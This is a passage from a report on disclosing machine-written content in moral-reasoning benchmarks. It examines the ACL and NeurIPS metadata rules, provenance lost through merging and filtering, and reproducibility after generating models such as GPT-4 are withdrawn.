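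The raw generations are harder to release when the test set is private, because the unedited version of a scenario would reveal most of the final one. Builders can still report how many scenarios the model wrote, how many they rejected and why, and how heavily people edited the rest. They can also release the raw generations for the public half.

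## What conference checklists and metadata standards ask authors to disclose

In 2018 Bender and Friedman proposed the data statement, a template for describing the people behind a collection of text. Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a longer list of questions about a dataset's purpose, collection, labelling and maintenance. Both date from a time when people wrote and labelled nearly all the data. A data statement, for example, gives the basic demographic and geographic characteristics of the people who wrote the text. These characteristics don't apply to a language model, and the template had no obvious place for a model's name and version.

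Conferences have since turned parts of these templates into requirements, and some of them now cover models.

### The ACL checklist

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs several of the main conferences on language processing. Authors who submit through its shared review system, ACL Rolling Review, fill in a checklist of 23 questions. ACL Rolling Review last revised the checklist for the October 2024 cycle, and Jinnath and Zhao (2026) still treat that version as current in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*

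The first question in Part D is whether the authors used human annotators. Those who did must say whether they reported the instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethics approval, and the annotators' demographics. There is no equivalent part for models. If a model wrote and labelled every item in a benchmark, the authors can truthfully answer "no" to the first question and skip the rest of Part D.

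Question E1 may be an exception. It covers AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot used "in your research, coding, or writing", which arguably includes having GPT-4o write a thousand dilemmas. But authors can easily read the question as being about help with the paper. In one sample answer from Jinnath and Zhao, the authors report using tools such as Grammarly for small grammatical corrections. A benchmark builder who answers the same way will disclose the grammar checker but leave out the model that wrote the items. E1 also includes no request for a version, a prompt or a list of the affected items.

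No question on the checklist is specifically about which model wrote the items or the labels, but careful authors can report this under other questions. Models count as "artifacts" in Part B, where the guidance is to state the version of any artifact used, and question C4 covers the settings of existing software packages. However, an answer such as "GPT-4o, see section 4" could refer to a model that the authors tested rather than the one that wrote the test.

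Authors may also answer "no". ACL Rolling Review doesn't reject a paper for this if they explain why or supply the missing information. It rejects papers without review if the authors systematically give neither explanations nor section references, and it may do so if they fill in the checklist incorrectly or misleadingly.

### What the published checklists contain

Until 2025, normally only the people handling a submission could see its completed checklist. In ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the organisers announced that they would publish the checklist of every accepted paper, starting with EMNLP 2025, one of the ACL's large conferences. They hoped authors would think more carefully if they knew others would see their answers.

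Jinnath and Zhao collected the resulting 3,214 checklists, which contain 73,922 answers, and used a language model to extract the answers from the published files. They checked 2,911 extracted entries by hand and found three errors.

They then looked for contradictions, where authors answer "no" to an opening question and "yes" to one that depends on it. They report contradictions in 6% of checklists in their abstract, but their results give 281 of 1,809 papers (15.5%) in the main track and 18.1% in Findings, the conference's second tier of accepted papers. The higher figures are better to use because the published counts support them.

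In 77 main-track papers (4.3%), authors answered on the checklist that they had used no human annotators, but then answered "yes" to a question about how they had treated their annotators. These contradictory answers leave it unclear whether people labelled a dataset.

Jinnath and Zhao also examined 2,074 "no" answers in the main track that needed a justification. Of these justifications, 44.9% were empty or had at most ten words. Word count measures effort better than content, because "We used gpt-4o-2024-05-13 through the API" would count as too brief, even though it identifies the generator exactly. The 213 empty justifications, about a tenth of the total, are clearer failures.

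Their main evidence of surface compliance is that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. Treating all of those answers as surface compliance may be too harsh. ACL Rolling Review says in its guidance that it expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, so some of the answers are probably honest.

The "yes" answers may be a bigger problem for disclosure. Authors support a "yes" by citing a section of their paper, and Jinnath and Zhao found cases where the cited section didn't address the question. They didn't count these cases, but they released the answers with the text of most of the cited sections, so someone else could. The same data could be used to count how many builders of moral benchmarks mention a generator under E1.

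Publishing the checklists gave auditors another document to search, though authors may have revised the paper after completing the checklist. There is no good evidence that publishing them improved the answers. Jinnath and Zhao had no private checklists from earlier years to compare with the public ones, and about one in six checklists contained a contradiction even though the authors knew it would become public.

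Authors may also have an incentive to answer "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite a 2023 study of an older ACL checklist, in which Magnusson and colleagues examined 10,405 anonymous submissions. Papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often, and some authors gave the same answer to every question.

### The NeurIPS rules for datasets

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a track for evaluations and datasets. Authors who submit a new dataset there must supply a Croissant file, which describes the dataset in a standard machine-readable format from the MLCommons consortium. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face generate much of this file automatically.

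*CroissantMiner* (2026) notes that the automatic part of Croissant metadata covers only the structure of the data, while details of provenance and annotators appear only in the paper. Over 700,000 datasets now have Croissant metadata, but that figure is weak evidence of how many disclose where their content came from. The basic format also has little room for this information. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires every file to name a person or an organisation as its creator.

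In 2026, NeurIPS also began to require eight "Responsible AI" fields. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, explain that the new fields should help researchers to understand how a dataset was made and when they can use it. Five of the fields cover limitations, biases, sensitive information, intended uses and social impact. The other three deal with origin:

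- **rai:hasSyntheticData** is a yes/no field for whether the dataset contains synthetic data.
- **prov:wasDerivedFrom** lists the source datasets. For synthetic data, authors point to the seed data, such as example dilemmas in a prompt.
- **prov:wasGeneratedBy** lists the activities that produced the dataset, such as collection, cleaning and annotation, and the people or software responsible.

Under the NeurIPS hosting guidelines, leaving out any of the eight fields may be grounds for rejection. Beyond a yes/no answer about synthetic data, however, NeurIPS encourages but does not require authors to describe how they made it. For the activities field, it advises them to document "the seeds or prompts used or the synthetic data generator used". Because of the second "or", a team could supply its prompts without naming the model, as the *MoReBench* paper did.

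The NeurIPS organisers ask for much more in the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for completing the file. They want the generator's name and version, the prompting strategy, the seed data and how the authors validated the output. If a model labelled the data first and people then reviewed the labels, authors should describe how the two worked together. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment showed that this detail affects how far readers can trust the labels. But the organisers only "strongly" encourage authors to document the generation process, and authors can bypass the form by editing the file themselves.

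The table compares both venues on the information that a reader needs about a generator.

| Information | ACL checklist | NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model wrote any content | No direct question | Required yes/no field |
| Generator's name | No direct question | Guidance accepts seeds or prompts instead; requested in the editor |
| Generator's version | No direct question | Requested in the editor |
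| Date of generation | No question | Guidance mentions the collection period |
| Prompts | No question | Guidance accepts the generator's name instead; strategy requested in the editor |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | No direct question | No question |
| Raw generations | No question | No question |
| How people checked the output | Part D, if the authors count the checkers as annotators | Guidance mentions quality control and agreement |

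The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines also include a general rule about language models, which the dataset track follows. Authors should document any "important, original, or non-standard" use of a language model in their method, but needn't mention routine help such as spell checking. Writing a benchmark's test items surely counts as important. This rule is better suited to disclosing machine-written items than the ACL's E1, which covers grammar correction and research use in one question, but it doesn't require authors to report the model version.

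According to the NeurIPS (2026) author FAQ, a submission that introduces no new data, such as an audit of an existing benchmark, does not need a Croissant metadata file. Benchmark builders who keep part of a test set private describe that part in the paper, and the metadata rules apply to the public part.

In its call for papers, NeurIPS requires code if the main contribution is a data generator or another reusable program. A team that submits a program for writing dilemmas must therefore release the program. If the team instead submits 2,000 dilemmas written by that program as a finished dataset, NeurIPS encourages it to release the code but doesn't always require it.

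### Problems with the yes/no field

The synthetic-data field applies to the whole dataset, so a benchmark with one model-written dilemma among 10,000 gets the same "yes" as one written entirely by a model.

The field is also ambiguous about labels. In the NeurIPS editor, authors should choose "yes" if the dataset includes any "synthetically generated content". Either answer would be reasonable for MACHIAVELLI, where only the labels are machine-made, depending on whether labels count as content. In the editor, only the advice on the activities field mentions models that classify or label data.

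MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) has an older field, for machine annotation tools, that would have suited labels better. Entries should include enough detail to replicate the annotation. An early version of NeurIPS's 2026 rules listed this field among 20 to complete "where relevant", but it isn't among the eight that NeurIPS finally required.

The synthetic-data field, by contrast, does not appear in the 2024 specification. MIT's *RAI Metadata*, the guide to a program that generates Croissant files, explains that the program therefore writes the answer under its own field name, cb:hasSyntheticData. An auditor who searches files only for the NeurIPS name would miss these answers.

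Earlier releases of the same program could also reverse an author's answer. If the author typed "false" in quotation marks, the program read it as "true", and the file declared synthetic content. The current release rejects such an entry. An unexplained "true" in a file from an older release may be an error.

### Two ways to complete the same fields

Suppose a team submits a benchmark of 2,000 dilemmas about neighbours, such as the story about Dana and the plants. A model wrote the dilemmas and people labelled them. The table shows two ways to fill in the eight required fields, with the activities field split into three steps.

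| Field | Minimal version | Informative version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes |
| Source datasets | Link to the project's home page | Link to the 50 human-written dilemmas used as examples in the prompt |
| Activities: writing | "Scenarios were generated and cleaned." | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 wrote 3,000 dilemmas through OpenAI's API on 3–14 June 2024, at temperature 1. The full prompt is in the repository. |
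| Activities: review | Nothing further | Two editors rejected 1,000 dilemmas and reworded 450 of the rest. The repository has all 3,000 unedited texts. |
| Activities: labelling | "Annotators labelled the data." | Five UK adults, recruited on Prolific, judged each dilemma without seeing a model's answer. Agreement was 0.61. |
| Biases | "The data may contain biases." | Students in one city wrote all 50 examples. A third of the dilemmas concern noise or parking. |
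| Limitations | "English only." | English only. The dilemmas don't cover family or work. |
| Intended uses | "Evaluating language models." | Comparing models' verdicts with those of UK adults. Nobody has tested whether scores predict how a model acts. |
| Sensitive information | "None." | The characters are invented. A separate file gives the annotators' age bands. |
| Social impact | "Supports safer AI." | Developers may present a high score as proof of good moral judgment in general. The dataset card warns against this. |

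Both versions should pass the automatic NeurIPS validator if the rest of the file is in order. The validator checks whether the file is valid JSON (a standard text format for data), follows the Croissant format and includes the required fields, and whether a program can load the records. It does not assess the quality of the answers.

The minimal version contains no false statements, but a reader couldn't use it to rerun the generation. A reader couldn't even tell that a language model was involved, because "Scenarios were generated" could also describe a program that fills in templates. The informative version covers all six fields in the earlier test of disclosure in only a few lines. It includes the temperature and the unedited texts, which NeurIPS does not request.

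The informative version still doesn't identify which 450 dilemmas the editors reworded. The latest version of Croissant could record this because, according to MLCommons (2026), it can attach provenance to a dataset, a file or an individual record, and can name the people or software responsible. NeurIPS doesn't require provenance for individual records, but the team could simply add a column that marks each dilemma as edited or unedited.

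If GPT-4o had also supplied the labels, the yes/no answer in the synthetic-data field would stay the same. Only the labelling entry would change, and in the minimal version the team might write only "The data was labelled." A reader who looked only at the synthetic-data field would not learn that GPT-4o supplied the labels, which is the fact that matters most for interpreting the scores.

### Who checks the answers

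Human reviewers have to catch vague answers that the validator accepts. Under the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, reviewers receive an automated report on the file but must also judge whether the authors documented the data adequately. They should report empty or placeholder text, which can lead to rejection without further review. Authors can fix unclear text when they reply to the reviews. The minimal answers for the neighbour benchmark would probably count as unclear text.

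The same guidelines list limitations, biases, sensitive information, intended uses and social impact as things reviewers should look for in the Responsible AI fields. They don't mention the three fields about origin, so reviewers who follow the list closely could approve a file without considering who or what wrote the data.

Some reviewers may not examine the dataset at all. When NeurIPS surveyed its dataset-track reviewers after the 2025 conference, 11% of respondents said they had relied entirely on the paper. Only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers responded, and they were probably more conscientious than average, so the true share could well be higher.

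### Whether required fields improve disclosure

NeurIPS 2025 also provides some evidence that authors are more likely to fill in a field when it is required. The conference required the basic Croissant fields but not the Responsible AI ones. Most accepted papers included the required metadata. In the first round of submissions, 4.9% lacked a dataset description and 3.5% lacked a web address. Few submissions included the optional Responsible AI fields.

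This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the requirement. Over 80% of the accepted papers used hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle, which fill in the basic fields automatically, but authors have to write the Responsible AI fields themselves. The difference between the two groups of fields could therefore be due to the work involved as well as the rules.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined whether papers described human annotation better after ACL introduced its checklist in 2022. They scored each annotation task by the share of relevant details that the paper reported, then compared the scores after 2022 with the scores expected if the earlier trend had continued.

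Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and slightly in 2022. They continued to improve afterwards, but more slowly than before. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate improvement.

A change in the kind of work researchers publish doesn't explain the slowdown. Papers that use people to evaluate models tend to report less and became much more common after 2022, but scores in dataset papers levelled off at about the same time.

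Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that the ACL checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, partly because NeurIPS had introduced a similar checklist in 2021. Their study has no comparison group of papers without a checklist, so it can't establish whether the checklist made a difference. The ACL also lets authors answer "no" with an explanation, which makes its checklist a weaker test of compulsory disclosure than the NeurIPS fields.

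The 2026 NeurIPS papers offer a more direct test for machine-written data. The conference scheduled its decisions for 24 September 2026 and requires the datasets in accepted papers to be public. Someone could then count how many files with a "yes" in the synthetic-data field also list a generator and its version. Comparing the result with how often dataset papers from 2025 gave the same details would provide a first estimate of the new rule's effect.

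## Keeping track of origin when datasets are merged, filtered and reused

A Croissant file describes a dataset as its builders released it. If another team copies part of the dataset into a larger collection, they can easily leave out that description.

Suppose a team builds a collection of everyday dilemmas and copies 500 rows from the neighbour benchmark, including the story about Dana and the plants. The team keeps only the text and label of each row, and cites the neighbour benchmark in a list of sources. A third team then uses the collection and cites only the collection. A reader of the third paper has to go back through two others to learn that GPT-4o wrote some of the dilemmas. Even then, the reader can't tell which ones, because no column records each row's source.

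Bean and colleagues found that 7.7% of the benchmarks in their review took all their items from another benchmark. In a checklist for reused data, they recommend that builders document the reuse, report the strengths and limitations of the older dataset, compare scores on the old and new versions, and explain any changes. A team could do all this without mentioning who or what wrote the items, unless it counted machine authorship as a limitation.

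### Which moral datasets descend from which

Clausen and colleagues mapped which of the 45 moral datasets in their survey draw on earlier ones, and the map connects 27 of them. A solid arrow means the later dataset includes part of the earlier one, and a dashed arrow means its builders used the earlier items as examples. The difference matters because an item modelled on an earlier one has a new author, unlike a copied item.

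They write that the "vast majority" of the datasets trace back to ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101, but by their own lists only 23 of 45 (51%) do. That count includes the three themselves and 20 later datasets that descend from at least one of them.

GenMO, TrustLLM and SafetyBench each draw on both ETHICS and Social-Chem-101. A team that merged TrustLLM with SafetyBench could therefore include the same original item twice and treat the copies as independent evidence.

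Thirteen of the 27 connected datasets contain machine-made content. All thirteen except MoralChoice combine it with material from an older dataset, so readers can learn little about the origin of any one item from a single statement about the whole dataset.

Translation can hide where a label came from. MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, built its moral questions on ETHICS, and MMMLU and Global-MMLU then translated them into other languages. Clausen and colleagues point out that MMMLU's moral questions cover only the moral standards of the United States in 2020. Global-MMLU describes a review for cultural appropriateness, but the American scope remained. A model answering in another language is therefore still scored against American standards.

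### From MoralChoice to TrustLLM

The first step in this chain is well documented. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* names both generators and gives the number of scenarios before and after filtering. GPT-4 wrote 1,142 clear-cut scenarios. The researchers removed duplicates and incoherent cases, then three annotators judged whether one action in each remaining scenario was clearly preferable, which left 687 scenarios.

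TrustLLM (Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a much broader benchmark. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), a review, describes it as a test of 16 models on more than 30 datasets, covering topics such as truthfulness and safety as well as ethics. Clausen and colleagues connect it to MoralChoice on their map. They say the machine-written scenarios in both were generated from prompts with no examples for the clear-cut cases and a few examples for the ambiguous ones.

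These are probably the same scenarios. If so, the survey's count of 24 datasets with machine-made content includes one set of scenarios twice. Correcting this would barely change the percentage, but double counting could matter more in an audit with many collections.

If a paper cites only TrustLLM, readers have to find out which of the benchmark's 30 or more datasets supplied a particular moral scenario, then read that dataset's paper to learn about the generator.

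Information about origin can also disappear when researchers reuse MoralChoice directly. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) has a paragraph on the dataset that covers the ten moral rules behind it, the two types of scenario and the size of each set, but doesn't mention that models wrote the scenarios.

It also describes one of the two actions in the ambiguous scenarios as fitting common sense better, but the original researchers say that neither action is clearly preferable. Their human labels for these scenarios record only which rules each action breaks, so scoring a model on choosing the "better" action would require a reference answer that MoralChoice doesn't supply.

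### From DailyDilemmas to MoReBench and its reanalysis

*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) started with actions from Social-Chem-101, such as eating food that one doesn't like. GPT-4 wrote one dilemma around each action, then a short story about what could go wrong with each choice. GPT-4 also listed the people involved and the values at stake, so the value labels are machine-made as well.

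GPT-4 produced more than 50,000 dilemmas. Chiu and colleagues dropped every value that appeared in fewer than 100 of them, sorted the dilemmas into 17 topics and drew 80 from each. The resulting 1,360 dilemmas are less than 3% of the output, and every topic has equal weight regardless of how often GPT-4 wrote about it.

Chiu and colleagues name GPT-4 as the generator in their introduction, but their abstract doesn't mention a generator. They also show how GPT-4's tendencies affected the dataset. For example, truthfulness accounts for more than half of the content they could match to Aristotle's virtues.

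Snoswell and colleagues' mistake about forum posts is understandable. Social-Chem-101 draws partly on Reddit, and Chiu and colleagues compared their dilemmas with 30 Reddit posts to check that the dilemmas were realistic.

*MoReBench*, which reuses some of these dilemmas, describes DailyDilemmas as covering topics on which people ask each other for advice, and doesn't mention GPT-4 in that description. Chiu was a lead author of both papers, so the team knew where the dilemmas came from.

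The share of scenarios that came from DailyDilemmas is also unclear. The builders report that the model acts as an adviser in 58.6% of the scenarios, but some of those started as cases from the ethics literature and other collections.

Zhu and Lazar reused MoReBench's 500 public scenarios for their 2026 reanalysis, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* They state that philosophers wrote the rubrics but do not say who or what wrote the dilemmas, and they cite MoReBench but not DailyDilemmas. They also say each case has 10 to 30 criteria, whereas the MoReBench paper reports 20 to 49.

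| Work | What changed | What the researchers report about machine authorship |
|---|---|---|
| DailyDilemmas | GPT-4 wrote dilemmas and value labels from Social-Chem-101 actions | They name GPT-4 in the paper but not in the abstract |
| MoReBench | A model lengthened some dilemmas, and experts wrote rubrics | They call the longer versions synthetic, but don't name the model beside the prompts or mention GPT-4's earlier role |
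| Zhu and Lazar | Two models rewrote part of the rubrics | They name both models, but don't discuss the origin of the dilemmas |

Zhu and Lazar's changes to the rubrics created another kind of mixed authorship. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 human-written criteria and proposed new wording for those it considered too specific. Gemini 3.1 Pro then accepted or replaced each proposal. This process changed 5,043 criteria (44%). For example, one criterion originally required an answer to explain that refusing medication would leave a therapist without a clear way forward. The new version asks for the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on treatment options. It expresses a philosopher's idea in a model's wording, so neither "human-written" nor "model-written" fully describes it.

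Because Zhu and Lazar kept the changed and unchanged criteria apart, they could rescore five models on each group and show how the rewriting affected the scores.

| Criteria | Scores with original wording | Scores after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 5,043 changed | 52.0–59.3 | 94.2–96.5 |
| 6,407 unchanged | 84.2–88.4 | 84.6–88.2 |

If someone shared the revised rubrics without marking which rows had changed, a later user would see only that average scores had risen from about 71 to 89.

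Because Zhu and Lazar name the models that did the rewriting, readers can also check whether those models' scores rose more than others'. GPT-5.4's score rose by 19.6 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 17.3, compared with an average of 18.4, so there is no clear sign that either model benefited from its own wording.

A different model would have changed a different set of criteria. In a sample of 100 cases, GPT-5.4 judged 52% of the human criteria general enough, while Kimi K2.5 accepted 70%. Only 24% failed with all three judges that Zhu and Lazar tried. A record that a criterion was "revised by AI" would therefore be incomplete without the name of the model.

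### How a filter changes the mix

Filtering can make a dataset's description wrong even if nobody edits an item. Suppose a team merges several datasets into one of 10,000 items, 40% of them labelled by a model. The team then applies a filter that keeps half of the human-labelled items and 90% of the model-labelled ones. The model-labelled share rises to about 55%, so a description that still gives it as 40% is wrong.

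| | Before | Share kept | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled | 6,000 | 50% | 3,000 |
| Model-labelled | 4,000 | 90% | 3,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 66% | 6,600 |
| Model-labelled share | 40% | | 55% |

If the team copies the dataset card from the unfiltered version, the card still gives the share as 40%. In general, if *p* is the original model-labelled share, and the filter keeps a fraction *m* of the model-labelled items and *h* of the human-labelled ones, the new share is:

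*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*h*)

A filter that removes disputed items could easily raise the share of items labelled by a model. Five people may disagree about whether a character in a scenario acted wrongly, but a model that gives one answer per item produces no disagreement for the filter to detect. The filter would remove many hard cases labelled by people and keep equally hard ones labelled by a model.

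The change also affects scores. Suppose a tested model matches 90% of the model-made labels and 70% of the human ones. It scores 78% before filtering and 81% afterwards, although its answers are no better. If a second team then filters the data at the same keep rates, the model-labelled share rises again, to 68%.

In MoralChoice, for example, filtering changed how much of the dataset came from each of its two generators. The researchers kept about 60% of GPT-4's clear-cut scenarios but only 32% of the other generator's 2,100 ambiguous ones, so GPT-4's share rose from about 35% before filtering to 50% in the final dataset. Readers can calculate these shares only because *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* gives the counts for both stages.

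Using Zhu and Lazar's check for overly specific criteria as a filter would also change the share of criteria written by models. Averaged over the three judges, 80.8% of model-written criteria passed, compared with 59.6% of human-written ones. At those rates, filtering a collection with 40% model-written criteria would raise that share to 47%. Rejecting those human-written criteria may be right, but the builders would still need to update the dataset card.

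### The Data Provenance Initiative

The best-known attempt to reconstruct lost records comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, whose researchers trace the sources, creators and licences of AI datasets. In 2023 they audited more than 1,800 text datasets. They found that licence information on popular hosting sites was missing more than 70% of the time and had an error rate above 50%.

In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), the group extended the audit to nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. Many source restrictions were therefore missing from the datasets' licences.

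Hosting sites may have improved since these audits. The audits mostly cover training data rather than benchmarks, and these figures are about licences, not about who wrote the text. But a licence has legal consequences and usually has its own field on a hosting site, so if licences are lost this often when datasets are reused, the name of a generator is unlikely to be kept more reliably.

### Fields to keep for every row

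Clausen et al. and Bean et al. both recommend building new datasets instead of reusing old ones. This would prevent some inherited problems, but a new dataset can still draw on older ones. For example, every dilemma in DailyDilemmas, a new dataset in 2024, started from an action in Social-Chem-101.

The more practical remedy is to store each item's history in the same row as the item, so that anyone who copies the whole row also copies the history. The table shows a possible record for Dana's story after the second team copied it into the larger collection and shortened it.

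| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | everyday-004217 |
| Parent | neighbours-0312, version 1.0 |
| Relation to parent | Copied, then altered |
| Writer | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 |
| Edits, in order | A human editor cut the last sentence; gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 shortened the rest |
| Earlier texts | Text 1 (unedited) and text 2 (after the human edit) |
| Label | Wrong (four of five) |
| Labellers | UK adults, who saw no model answer |
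| Text they judged | Text 2 |
| Last changed | Version 1.2 of the collection |

The "text they judged" field is easy to overlook. It shows that the five people read the story before a model shortened it, so nobody has labelled the current text. A cautious user could go back to the longer version or ask new annotators to judge the short one. If the record showed only "human label", the user wouldn't know that the label was for the longer version.

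The relation field should show whether an item was copied, altered, translated or used as an example, much as the arrows do on Clausen and colleagues' map. Without this information, a dilemma that GPT-4 wrote based on a Social-Chem-101 action could look like a crowdworker's own text.

Builders should give each item a fixed identifier, because row numbers change when someone sorts or filters the file. They shouldn't reuse that identifier for another item, even after deleting the first. They can also add a hash, a short code calculated from the text, to show whether the wording has changed. A hash can't replace the identifier because it changes when someone corrects even a comma.

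Each release needs a version number and a list of changes, and the old files should stay available. Builders should also recalculate the percentages on the dataset card from the row fields each time they publish. In the filtering example, a short script would have updated the figure from 40% to 55%. Builders can't calculate these percentages from the list of source datasets that NeurIPS requires, because it doesn't show which rows came from which source.

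### Items with more than one author

Builders need a fixed rule for items that both people and models have worked on. The simplest is to count an item as machine-made if a model wrote or altered any of its text, even if a person edited it later. The dataset's card can then divide the items into four groups: people only, people then model, model then people, and model only. If people and models alternated more than once, whoever wrote the item first determines which of the two mixed groups it belongs in, and the list of edits shows the later changes.

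Under this rule, 6,407 criteria in the revised MoReBench rubrics count as "people only" and 5,043 as "people then model". The D2VBench dilemmas that annotators made harder count as "model then people".

Under this strict rule, a human-written story counts as machine-made even if a model only corrected one spelling mistake. Anyone who has the earlier text can measure how much changed and apply a looser rule. A user who receives only a loose classification can't make it stricter.

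Datasets should record the origin of labels as well. If a person approved a label that a model had suggested, the record should show both steps, because the suggestion may have swayed the person. Builders should also keep the individual votes. If a four-to-one vote is stored only as "wrong", nobody can use the split as a reference.

### What the record costs, and what it can't restore

Keeping several versions of each scenario takes little storage. The 1,000 scenarios in *MoReBench* average 195 words each, so together they take up a little over a megabyte, and three versions of each would take up less than four megabytes.

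Tracking origin mainly takes people's time. A script that calls a model can add the model's name and the date to each row with a line or two of code. Human editing is harder to record, because people often type over the old text in a spreadsheet. Merging is probably the most laborious step, since the team has to match differently named columns from every source and decide how to handle missing values. Annotators' names should stay out of the file, and a description such as "UK adults" is enough for most purposes. The parent dataset's licence may also limit which earlier texts a team can publish.

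For older datasets, much of the record of where items came from is lost. Searching for an item's source by matching identical text misses paraphrases and translations. A program can instead convert each text into numbers that represent its meaning and look for the closest match, but that match isn't necessarily the source. Chiu and colleagues used this method to find the three dilemmas most similar to each of their 30 Reddit posts, and judged only about half of the 90 results to be similar at all.

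Zhu and Lazar used similar software to compare criteria. They warn that it is insensitive to moral content, so two texts can score as very similar yet differ in an important detail. They therefore had a second model read the candidate pairs in context. An auditor tracing old dilemmas would need a similar check, preferably with a person judging the doubtful cases.

Even a correct match identifies only the parent. It doesn't show who edited the item or how individual annotators voted, and it can't recover the items that a filter removed. In the filtering example, suppose the builders know only the original model-labelled share, 40%, and the two file sizes, 10,000 and 6,600. The filtered file could contain from 600 to 4,000 model-labelled items, or 9% to 61%. The builders should enter "unknown" for those rows and replace the 40% on the dataset card with that range.

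## What can still be reproduced after the generating model is withdrawn

After a provider withdraws a model, outside researchers can still score new models on a benchmark's published items, but they normally can't regenerate the dataset by rerunning the original prompts because they no longer have access to the model. They can extend the dataset only with a different generator, and they then have to show that the new items are comparable with the old ones.

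### Scoring new models

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down text-davinci-003, which wrote most of MoralChoice's ambiguous scenarios, on 4 January 2024. The benchmark can still be used without that model. More than two and a half years after the shutdown, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) used 1,367 MoralChoice scenarios to measure how often two models choose the same action.

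Rescoring old models is harder. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* tested 28 models, 16 of them through providers' APIs. Eleven of the 16 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all eleven are past the shutdown dates in OpenAI's list and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The MoralChoice dataset includes the models' responses, so a researcher can still compare a new model with them on the original questions, but can't test the eleven withdrawn models on reworded questions.

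Scoring can also depend on a second model, which grades the answers. *MoReBench* uses the open-weight gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-5 to save money. This also makes the scoring more durable, because anyone with a copy of gpt-oss-120b can keep using it, while OpenAI plans to shut down the original GPT-5 snapshot on 11 December 2026, little more than a year after the paper appeared.

### Regenerating the dataset

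The exact text of machine-written items can be recovered only from an archive, because even the original model is unlikely to produce the same text again. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run of the MoralChoice prompts would have produced a different set of 2,000 ambiguous scenarios. The researchers would then have removed different duplicates and incoherent cases by hand.

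Once the generating model is withdrawn, researchers can no longer rerun it to get a fresh sample from the same process or to test a change to the prompt. A second batch of DailyDilemmas, for example, would show whether the tested models' value preferences depend on which dilemmas GPT-4 happened to write. Rerunning GPT-4 with one sentence of the prompt changed would show what difference that sentence made.

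If people labeled a benchmark's original items, people would also have to label any newly generated ones. Regenerating MoralChoice, for example, would mean using a model to write new scenarios and paying three annotators to judge each one.

### Extending the dataset

A different model can always write more items from the old prompts. But if tested models score lower on the new items, the cause could be the new generator rather than the topics. Gill and colleagues compared human-written and model-written questions and found that items written to the same specification can differ in difficulty.

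One way to check whether new items are comparable to the old ones is to mix the two, have the same annotators label them all, and see whether a set of models gets similar scores and rankings on each. The old items have to be labelled again because annotators recruited in 2026 may judge differently from those recruited in 2023.

ValuePrism has an unusual advantage if GPT-4 is withdrawn, because a model trained on its entries can still generate new ones. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used the dataset's 218,000 GPT-4-written values, rights and duties to train a smaller model called Kaleido, which they released in five sizes. Kaleido proposes 100 entries for each situation, and a filter removes the irrelevant and repetitive ones. In a comparison on 200 situations, people preferred the lists from the three largest versions to those from GPT-4.

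Anyone can use Kaleido to produce ValuePrism-style lists for new situations without GPT-4, but these lists may not be directly comparable with the originals. People favoured the versions of Kaleido that gave more than 11 entries per situation, whereas ValuePrism averages about seven. A test that counts how many listed values a model mentions would be harder with the longer lists.

### When the panel's generators disappeared

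The table shows when OpenAI withdrew, or plans to withdraw, the models that generated the panel's machine-made content. Each interval runs from the month the paper appeared to the month of withdrawal. Entries have two dates where "GPT-4" could mean more than one snapshot.

| Benchmark | Published | Generator | Withdrawal | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice, ambiguous | July 2023 | text-davinci-003 | 4 January 2024 | 6 months |
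| MoralChoice, clear-cut | July 2023 | GPT-4 | 26 March or 23 October 2026 | 32 or 39 months |
| ValuePrism | September 2023 | GPT-4 | 26 March or 23 October 2026 | 30 or 37 months |
| DailyDilemmas | October 2024 | GPT-4 | 26 March or 23 October 2026 | 17 or 24 months |
| Value-Informed Actions | January 2025 | Not named | Unknown | Unknown |
| UniMoral | February 2025 | Llama 3.1 and 3.3 (70B) | None, open-weight | None |
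| Artificial Moral Assistants | August 2025 | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 23 October 2026 | 14 months |
| Artificial Moral Assistants | August 2025 | gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 17 months |
| MoReBench, longer versions | October 2025 | Not named | Unknown | Unknown |

MACHIAVELLI is missing because Clausen and colleagues record only that its labels came from a closed model, which isn't enough to look up a date.

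As of 5 December 2026, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 is the only identified closed generator in the table that OpenAI still lists as available. Less than six weeks remain to rerun its part of the Artificial Moral Assistants benchmark. A faithful rerun is already impossible, because the larger model used with it has been withdrawn and *Beyond Ethical Alignment* doesn't specify which model did which step.

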